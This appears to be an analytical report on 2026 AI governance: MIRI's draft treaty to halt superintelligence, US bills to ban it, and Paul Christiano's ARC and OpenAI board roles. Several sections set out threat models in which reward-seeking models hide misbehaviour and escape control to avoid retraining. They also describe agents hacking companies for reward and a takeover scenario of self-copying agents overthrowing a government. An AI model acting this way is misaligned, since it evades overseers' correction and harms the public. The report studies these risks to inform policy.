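| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and they don't account for how likely each scenario is. Someone who thinks a halt has almost no chance of happening might still prefer a well-run national project. The low rating for the risk of war under a halt is also debatable, because the agreement the team drafted later that year permits military strikes.

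MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanied the book in September. In it, the institute again favored an immediate halt over an off switch, because it thought the situation was already out of hand. In November, the team expanded the draft into *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with notes on the treaties they borrow from. The team calls its numbers best guesses that need further study.

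### Who joins and what they may train

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later. Under Article I, members would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone in their territory build it. They would also promise to help, or at least not hinder, other members' efforts to stop outsiders from building it. The model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite it. Scher and colleagues want stronger promises because they think even one failure with superintelligence would be unacceptable.

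Article II defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human thinking that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the finished model could do, but nobody can reliably predict that beforehand, so they use compute thresholds, which are legal limits on the number of computing operations in a training run.

| Training run | Rule under Article IV |
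|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Developers report the run first, use only approved methods and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

The cap is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models of August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. Existing models face a tighter rule because developers have already released many of them publicly. Governments can't recall those models, but they can try to stop anyone from improving them much. Officials could also exempt particular projects, such as medical tools and self-driving cars.

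Article III puts an Executive Council in charge. Its initial members are the United States and China, and it acts only when all members agree. A technical body under a director-general does the daily work. In an emergency, this body can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

### Finding the chips

Software is easy to copy, but training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Article V would therefore require members to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen of these Nvidia AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

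The limit of 16 comes from the training rules. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them would reach the cap in

10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or about two years. They would reach the monitoring threshold in a week. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore do small runs but would find a banned one impractically slow.

Under Article VI, officials would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because so few companies are involved. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A factory that officials can't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

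Under Article VII, inspectors would then check how the chips are being used. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some declared computations to see whether the results match. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training requires much faster connections than running a finished model, so this limit would let a company keep offering an existing chatbot but stop it from training a new one. If inspectors couldn't tell how the chips were being used, the owner would have to switch them off.

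Small clusters are the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues give this timetable:

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach the 10²⁴ cap | When authorities should have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

This doesn't fit Article V, which gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. A cluster of just under 100 chips might stay hidden for two years, long enough for about six banned runs.

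### Restricting research

Researchers could still find ways to do more with fewer chips, so Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers methods for training a model on scattered chips, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Officials would monitor some of this work and ban the rest, and members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. AI for a particular use, such as discovering drugs, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default.

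Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could plausibly track a group that size. But millions of people know the basics of AI, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few of them working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

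### Violations and withdrawal

Article X of the proposed agreement protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. It also lets inspectors visit a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the Executive Council must approve each visit unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Either could also block a ruling under Article XI that it had broken the agreement. The two countries with the most advanced AI would therefore have to rely mainly on their own intelligence agencies to detect each other's violations.

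Article XII of the proposed agreement would let any member act against a country or group if it has credible evidence that they are trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, the member must first try other measures, such as sanctions. It may then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It must publicly explain the purpose of its actions and stop once the danger is over. The other members promise not to retaliate.

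This is a more careful version of the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed in TIME in 2023. Scher and colleagues argue that countries would defend themselves anyway, and that clear rules make violations less likely and limit the abuse of force. Clear rules should help among members, but a nuclear power outside the agreement would not have accepted them, so the danger of escalation is the same as in Yudkowsky's version.

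Article XIII lets the technical body test new models and recommend changes to the limits. Under Article XIV, the council can amend the agreement and holds a review conference every three years. Ordinary members may suggest amendments, but the council doesn't have to adopt them.

Article XV lets a country leave with a year's notice. The country must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and other members may still attack it if it later tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues found no real precedent for such strict exit terms. They want to prevent a repeat of what happened with North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

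### What better algorithms do to a fixed cap

As Yudkowsky had pointed out in TIME, better algorithms make any fixed limit less strict. Scher and colleagues assumed that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. A month after they published, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty, and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. At that rate, a run at the cap after two years would achieve what once took

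10²⁴ × 6² = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

or 36 times as much computation. To keep the original level of ability out of reach, officials would have to lower the cap to about 2.8 × 10²², not far above the level at which monitoring begins. An undeclared cluster of 16 chips could reach that figure in 20 days instead of two years. To restore the two-year margin, they would have to lower the limit on undeclared clusters from 16 chips to less than half of one. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so the new limit would equal roughly one to four of them.

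Anthropic has since disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most advanced of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying computing power. A reply pointed out that Kaplan wrote "most", so the strongest models could have taken more operations than that.

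MIRI's cap is 100 times lower than 10²⁶ operations, so it would still rule out new models on that scale. But at sixfold progress a year, it would take only about 2.6 years before a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model of 2026 without exceeding the cap.

The draft deals with gains in training efficiency mainly by banning the research that produces them, and Christiano has also called for work on algorithms to stop. Developers doing monitored runs would have to use methods from an approved list, and officials could lower the limits if tests showed that models were still improving. Chips are much easier to monitor than research, but the limits on chips will not last long unless the research ban works. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer, cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about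 two years of ordinary progress.

Companies are discussing a different kind of limit. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that each company base its limit on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better algorithms lower the loss, so this limit would account for progress that a compute threshold misses. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted that the measure doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

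A cap on training also doesn't restrict existing models. Scher and colleagues allowed people to keep running them because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that they could do much to help build superintelligence. If a model can do AI research, governments would have to monitor what people use it for as well as what they train, which would be far more intrusive. Since August 2025, the longest time horizon METR has estimated has grown from about two hours to a work week. Scher and colleagues said their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that delay could make it insufficient, which has probably already happened.

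### Secret projects and Chinese participation

The most obvious way to defeat the agreement is to hide a data centre. Scher and colleagues answer that a large one needs a lot of electricity, special equipment and many workers, any of whom might talk. They think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters as small as 10,000 H100s, but a cluster of that size could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months. Smugglers have taken an estimated 100,000 to one million H100s into China. If 1,000 of these, or 1% of the lower estimate, stayed hidden in one place, they could exceed the cap in 12 days while using about as much power as 1,000 American homes. The agreement would make a secret project slower and riskier but could not rule one out, and Scher and colleagues concede that it is hard to predict how well their measures would work.

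China may also refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it might gain a couple of years. They accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, but think both would want one if they understood the danger. The draft gives China the same veto as the United States and lets each check on the other without relying on trust. This should make the agreement more attractive to China, but the United States would also lose its lead in AI, which American politicians may find hard to accept.

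The team suggests reaching a halt in stages. The two countries would start by promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential systems. They would then set up direct lines between officials and tell each other about large training runs. After that, they would negotiate binding limits and test inspection methods together. In a post on LessWrong, co-author Abecassis compares the agreement to a defensive alliance between former enemies who face a common threat. Both sides in such an alliance can usually see the threat, but here the governments would first have to agree that it exists.

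### The costs of a halt

In the August 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said that an ideal treaty would be effective, easy to verify and cheap, and admitted that his would not fully achieve all three. The team tries to spare ordinary users. Few individuals own 16 H100s, about as many as a well-funded university laboratory has, and people could keep using existing AI models. But the draft would also require permission to sell any chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology to countries outside the agreement, even chips unrelated to AI. Its definition of AI may also be too broad, and Scher and colleagues say they would need to refine it to clearly exclude spellcheckers. They don't want governments to monitor home computers, which is another reason the draft relies so heavily on the research ban.

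Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because an aligned superintelligence might put enormous power in the hands of one to ten people. They suggest limiting what officials may do, making the system transparent and sharing control among countries. Their argument about concentrated power should appeal most to readers who expect companies to solve alignment, since MIRI thinks a superintelligence built soon would obey nobody. Their reply also offers little to smaller countries, which would have to live under rules that only the council could change. Barnett and Scher had rated the risk of a lasting bad regime as medium even in their preferred scenario.

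The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have solved relevant problems for years and broadly agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want strong protections against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build the superintelligence. They expect this might take decades. In their view, a five-year pause might help a lot, but leaders can shorten a long halt more easily than they can recover from ending one too early.

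These conditions conflict with MIRI's other arguments. Yudkowsky believes that many alignment problems will appear only in systems strong enough to defeat humanity, so years of success with weaker systems would not show that the methods were ready. The research ban could also hinder alignment research. RLHF began as alignment research and became a standard way to make chatbots more useful, and a similar discovery during a halt might be illegal to publish. Scientists might agree that alignment was solved and still be wrong, and the draft includes no safe way to check.

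### Contact with governments

In 2024 and 2025, members of the team joined working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. They wanted the code to deal with the risk of misaligned AI. MIRI reported in December 2025 that Bourgon had just testified before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. As part of an expert panel, Scher had also spoken about verification to the scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General.

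MIRI says that members of both houses of the US Congress have asked it which laws would help, and that it told them it was not expert in policy but offered the draft treaty as one possibility. No government has adopted the treaty, and Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for it did not yet exist. MIRI says political will often seems missing until it suddenly appears, for example after a crisis.

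### The 2026 bills to ban superintelligence

By September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain had proposed bills to prohibit superintelligent AI, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the best known of them, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill.

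The bill falls well short of MIRI's proposal because it would bind only the United States. The team estimates that a US-only pause might gain about six months. The pause would also end once the department finished its rules, whether or not anyone had solved alignment.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Cappelletti gave it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January 2027, which improves the bill's prospects. But President Trump has resisted calls for more AI oversight and could veto it. Reason reported in November that Casar's priority for the new Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

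No direct evidence connects MIRI with either country's bill. The American bill's definition of superintelligence resembles MIRI's, since it includes any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Some members of Congress had also told MIRI that the book influenced their thinking. But many others wanted a ban too. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for one in late 2025, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes calls from both industry and government for a pause on the most advanced AI. MIRI may have helped make the idea respectable, but the similar wording is weak evidence that MIRI shaped the bill.

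## Christiano's return to ARC and his seat on the OpenAI board

In 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director, with Jacob Hilton staying on as vice president of research. That September he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He had become more worried about losing control of AI, and he chose work that might help even if governments never agreed to a halt.

### The case for returning to ARC

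Christiano's case for ARC starts from how companies now train AI agents. They reward an agent for completing tasks and penalise any bad behaviour they notice. He thinks this may produce a model that still pursues reward but gets better at hiding what it does. A powerful model like this might eventually escape human control so that it could cheat without being penalised. It would also have a reason to hide its escape, because its developers would want to regain control and retrain it.

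Christiano would worry more about a model with a long-term goal of its own. Like Yudkowsky in *AGI Ruin*, he thinks such a model might behave well in every evaluation, in which case further training would make it smarter without correcting the goal.

Christiano still thinks existing alignment methods are more likely than not to be good enough in principle. He sees a 20–30% chance that they break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. AI could still take over even if the methods are adequate, because companies may apply them badly. If the methods do break down, people might still find new ones or agree not to build AI they can't control. His overall estimate of the risk of takeover is about the same, but he says this is partly a coincidence.

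One reader objected that it makes little sense to ask whether current methods will keep working when they already fail to align current models. The reader saw no technique in use that had a chance of scaling to superintelligence, and pointed out that AI agents had hacked several companies for weeks before the agents' developers noticed. Christiano answered that existing systems would not take over, and that developers could push existing methods much harder than they do. He added that this is one of the main arguments against a project like ARC, since helping companies apply ordinary methods well might do more good.

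He chose ARC anyway because he thinks the ordinary methods could all fail at the same time. If very capable models learn to pursue reward no matter how developers train them, adjusting the training won't help. Monitoring stops working once people can't recognise a malicious act even when someone points it out. Developers might then learn from better tests that a model is misaligned but have no way to fix it.

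Slowing down would give people some extra time, probably months or years. Christiano expects that period to be chaotic, with immediate threats taking up most of people's attention and AI systems still doing shallow work on questions that nobody has made precise. So he wants a few people to develop a fundamentally new approach before then. He thinks his 2016 description of prosaic AI fits the systems of 2026 well, and he expects broadly superhuman AI to look similar, so researchers can already see roughly what they are preparing for.

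In 2022 Christiano told Yudkowsky that researchers could learn from failures in weaker systems. He still thinks scientific study of such systems should make up the large majority of alignment work. But he would no longer count on people learning from failures how to fix their methods, because he sees no conceptual difference between a model that hacks Hugging Face for reward and a smarter one that tries to take over the US government.

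### What a 2% reduction means

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. ARC would have to find explanations of trained networks automatically and cheaply, including networks trained on real-world data, and use them to answer questions that sampling can't. He thinks success would cut the risk of takeover by a lot. Allowing for the likelihood of failure, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years reduces the risk by "a couple percent", for example from 20% to 19.6%:

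20% − 19.6% = 0.4 percentage points

0.4 / 20 = 0.02, or 2%

The 2% is a relative reduction, equivalent to an absolute reduction of 0.4 percentage points, or 1 chance in 250. Reading it as two percentage points would put the risk at 18% and overstate the benefit he claims by a factor of five.

The reduction is much smaller than 10% because success would not remove all the risk, and because some of that success might come later without ARC's present work. If success would halve the risk, ARC's present work would have to raise the chance of success by four percentage points, since 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. Christiano doesn't give separate figures for these two factors, and he counts some smaller benefits too.

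He argues that if every safety project with similar resources were equally promising, some would pay off and together they would greatly reduce the risk. About 35 would be enough to halve it, if each independently removed 2% of what remained:

0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49

But he also thinks very few opportunities are as good as ARC, so this is a way to judge whether ARC is worth funding rather than a forecast.

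The 10% estimate is hard for outsiders to check, but Christiano thinks that if the approach is wrong, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC is also hiring someone to automate as much of its technical work as possible, which would matter a great deal if superhuman AI arrived soon.

Another reader pointed out that if ARC succeeded, a compact explanation of how a model does something might show developers how to build an equally capable model much more cheaply. ARC would then have contributed to the kind of progress that Christiano now wants companies to stop.

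### The board seat and its powers

The OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September that Christiano was joining its board and the board's Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation is a nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards but did not mention that he has no vote on the company's.

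The committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, governs safety and security practices across OpenAI. It has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. If so, Christiano now shares the power to block a release, which he did not have in government.

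A veto over releases could still come too late for the danger he describes. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, happened during testing. If AI systems begin to improve themselves inside the company, people may lose control of them before anyone asks the committee to approve a release. In that case, the committee's general responsibility for safety practices would matter more, provided it allows the committee to stop internal work.

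Christiano gave up some of his government work to join OpenAI's board. He still advises the government's AI testing centre, but takes no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluation. This keeps an OpenAI board member from judging OpenAI or its competitors, but the centre loses one of its most experienced evaluators.

On the day of the announcement, Christiano (2026) explained his decision in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He meant this as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and he asked people to judge all AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

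Christiano's main worry was AI that does AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to automate this research fully within 18 months, and he thought it could take anything from several months to several years. Once the research was automated, every improvement would also produce better or more numerous automated researchers. He thought the next six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the transformer was invented, and that the result would be superintelligence. He called the evidence for such a rapid feedback loop very uncertain.

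At least one senior person at OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, shared some of this concern. *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (Deutscher, 2026) had reported his view in the same week. Christiano's statement cites a post by Pachocki on why rapid self-improvement may not be compatible with safe development.

### Working from inside

Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) noted that Christiano joined as OpenAI faced renewed scrutiny after its agents' break-ins. The day before his appointment, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher with similar fears, had resigned to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible AI development.

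The French press disagreed about what the appointment meant. Rahmoune (2026), in *OpenAI : un chercheur catastrophiste sur l'avenir de l'IA rejoint le conseil d'administration* on the technology site Clubic, called it proof that OpenAI was beginning to take safety seriously. Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) called it a very political signal that was not reassuring.

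The appointment alone can't settle this. A company gives up little by adding one worried expert to its board, and it gains from his reputation even if it ignores his advice. Christiano gains information and a vote that he could not have as an outside critic. But boards mostly work in private, so outsiders may never learn whether he changed a decision. As of September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's safety work, Сизов reported.

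A reader of Christiano's statement suggested measures that would make it easier for outsiders to judge the committee's work by the test Christiano proposed. OpenAI could name in advance the events that would make it stop, give independent people access to the evidence, protect staff who object, disclose incidents and set conditions for starting again.

### The November interview

Christiano spoke more urgently two months later. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in early November by calling an AI takeover a high risk within three years, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. A week later, on 16 November, Dwarkesh Patel published an interview in which Christiano spoke as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board. His 2026 estimates cover different events and depend on different conditions:

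| When | Event | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| On returning to ARC | Existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI | 20–30% | None |
| 9 September | Irreversible loss of control within one year | 4% | None |
| 9 September | Irreversible loss of control within three years | 15% | None |
| 16 November | AI takeover within one year | "more like" 10% than 1% | None |
| 16 November | AI takeover within one year | Significantly more than 10% | Developers take no precautions that would slow them much |
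| 16 November | Superintelligence within one year | About 1 in 3 | Developers don't slow down |

The one-year risk seems to rise from 4% to 10% in ten weeks, but the November answer is too rough to establish that. In relative terms, 4% is closer to 10% than to 1%, since it is a factor of 2.5 from 10% and a factor of 4 from 1%. His tone had clearly changed, though. In the interview he said that a hypothetical future risk had become "a pretty severe risk" within 6 to 12 months. Constantin's list of his reasons includes the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

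The one-in-three figure is also easy to misread. Patel's introduction describes it as the chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Christiano gave it as the chance of superintelligence itself, if developers don't slow down. He mentioned overthrowing the government separately, when he said it was urgent to find out whether AI able to do that was three, six or twelve months away. Patel's wording is fair, because Christiano was describing systems that people would have little chance of controlling. But the figure is his estimate that such a system will exist, and he thinks a takeover is less likely.

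In Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, there is also a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. This is a paraphrase and doesn't give a period. If it refers to cases in which superintelligence arrives within the year, the risk over that year would be

1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 17%

which fits Christiano's "significantly more" than 10%.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate published eleven days later, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely. Christiano's one-in-three chance is for a single year, so if developers don't slow down, he expects superintelligence much sooner than Erdil does.

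Christiano described how an AI takeover might happen. As the mathematician Häggström (2026) summarizes it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a group of AI agents gains control of the company that built it and copies itself onto outside computers. Billions of copies take over the systems that run on the internet, then overthrow the US government. Häggström compares the start of this scenario to a much larger version of the Hugging Face incident.

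Christiano did not think anyone had a reliable way to prevent this. He expected better scoring of AI behaviour to help for the next few generations of models, but thought no single current approach had a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence. The companies mostly hope that AI systems will solve alignment while improving themselves. He thinks things will probably end badly if those systems don't find something clever that people have missed.

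### A pause to improve security

In the same interview, Christiano called on companies to stop improving their methods for pretraining and reinforcement learning until they can protect those methods from theft. A company that finds its newest model dangerous can delay it, but this does little good if someone else can steal the model or the method and carry on. He wants the pause partly so that companies will be able to slow down later.

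He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. They reached the messaging service Slack or OpenAI's shared code, and had enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. Constantin reports that he thought fixing this would take at least several months, and possibly 6 to 12. Christiano's argument concerns methods that a thief could copy, so it doesn't require companies to withdraw the models they already sell.

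A security pause of 6 to 12 months could use up the whole American lead over China, which MIRI's governance team had put at about six months. Christiano's argument still has force, because a lead is worth little if theft can erase it in a day. But his plan works best if Chinese companies get many of their methods from American ones. If they mostly develop their own, American companies might have good security by the end of the pause but no lead.

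Christiano admitted that few people share his view. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but did not describe anyone's position. His proposal shows that joining the board has not kept him from publicly opposing some of OpenAI's most important work.

A speaker in Patel's later debate raised a different objection, that people still won't understand the stakes if a pause happens now. This is a good reason to save a scarce political opportunity for later. It is a weaker objection to better security, because thieves won't wait for the public to understand.

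### Christiano and MIRI at the end of 2026

Christiano's view is now close to the argument in MIRI's book. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and says most people could then die. He thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level will require domestic and international coordination. Mowshowitz thinks Christiano might have described much the same danger in 2016, except for the timing.

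Their overall estimates of catastrophe still differ, mainly because Christiano thinks people have a much better chance of improving alignment in time. If superintelligence built without better alignment had an 80% chance of taking over, and this were the only route to a takeover, an overall takeover risk of 25% would imply about a 31% chance that someone builds it that way. Yudkowsky's estimate of more than 90% requires it to be nearly certain both that someone builds it that way and that it then takes over. Soares's forecast for the next ten years also implies that a solution is unlikely.

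This is why Christiano and MIRI value current alignment research so differently. Christiano thinks existing methods might be enough for developers, and that ARC's work is a useful backup if they aren't. MIRI still funds a little alignment research but does not expect the field to succeed soon enough. Christiano also thinks the companies' main hope is that AI will solve alignment for us, though he considers this a poor thing to depend on. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that it will.

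Christiano would pause certain kinds of research until companies had secured their systems, while MIRI wants a worldwide ban that might last for decades, until people understand alignment far better or have become more intelligent themselves. Christiano thinks it less likely than not that the world could delay uncontrollable AI by as much as four years, even after dramatic evidence of danger. Four years would be far too short for MIRI's preferred route, since a child born with enhanced intelligence at the start of the halt would be only four years old when it ended.

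However, Christiano was only estimating how likely a delay of that length is, and said he was not commenting on whether it would be worth preparing for a longer one. MIRI doesn't think its proposed halt is likely either. But Christiano sees useful work to do even if there is never a long halt, while MIRI expects that nearly every future without one would end in disaster.

They also seek influence in different places. MIRI speaks to politicians and the public, and in May 2026 Bourgon was the guest on the podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (Greenberg, 2026). Christiano agrees that coordination is necessary, but thinks companies can do a lot before governments act, by slowing down, sharing evidence about risks and working towards common safety standards.

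If superintelligence could arrive within a year, OpenAI may make crucial decisions long before any treaty takes effect. That is a strong reason to want someone like Christiano on its safety committee. But MIRI's old objection still applies, because a cautious company can't stop a reckless one by itself. Even if Christiano persuades OpenAI to pause, its competitors will need to pause too.
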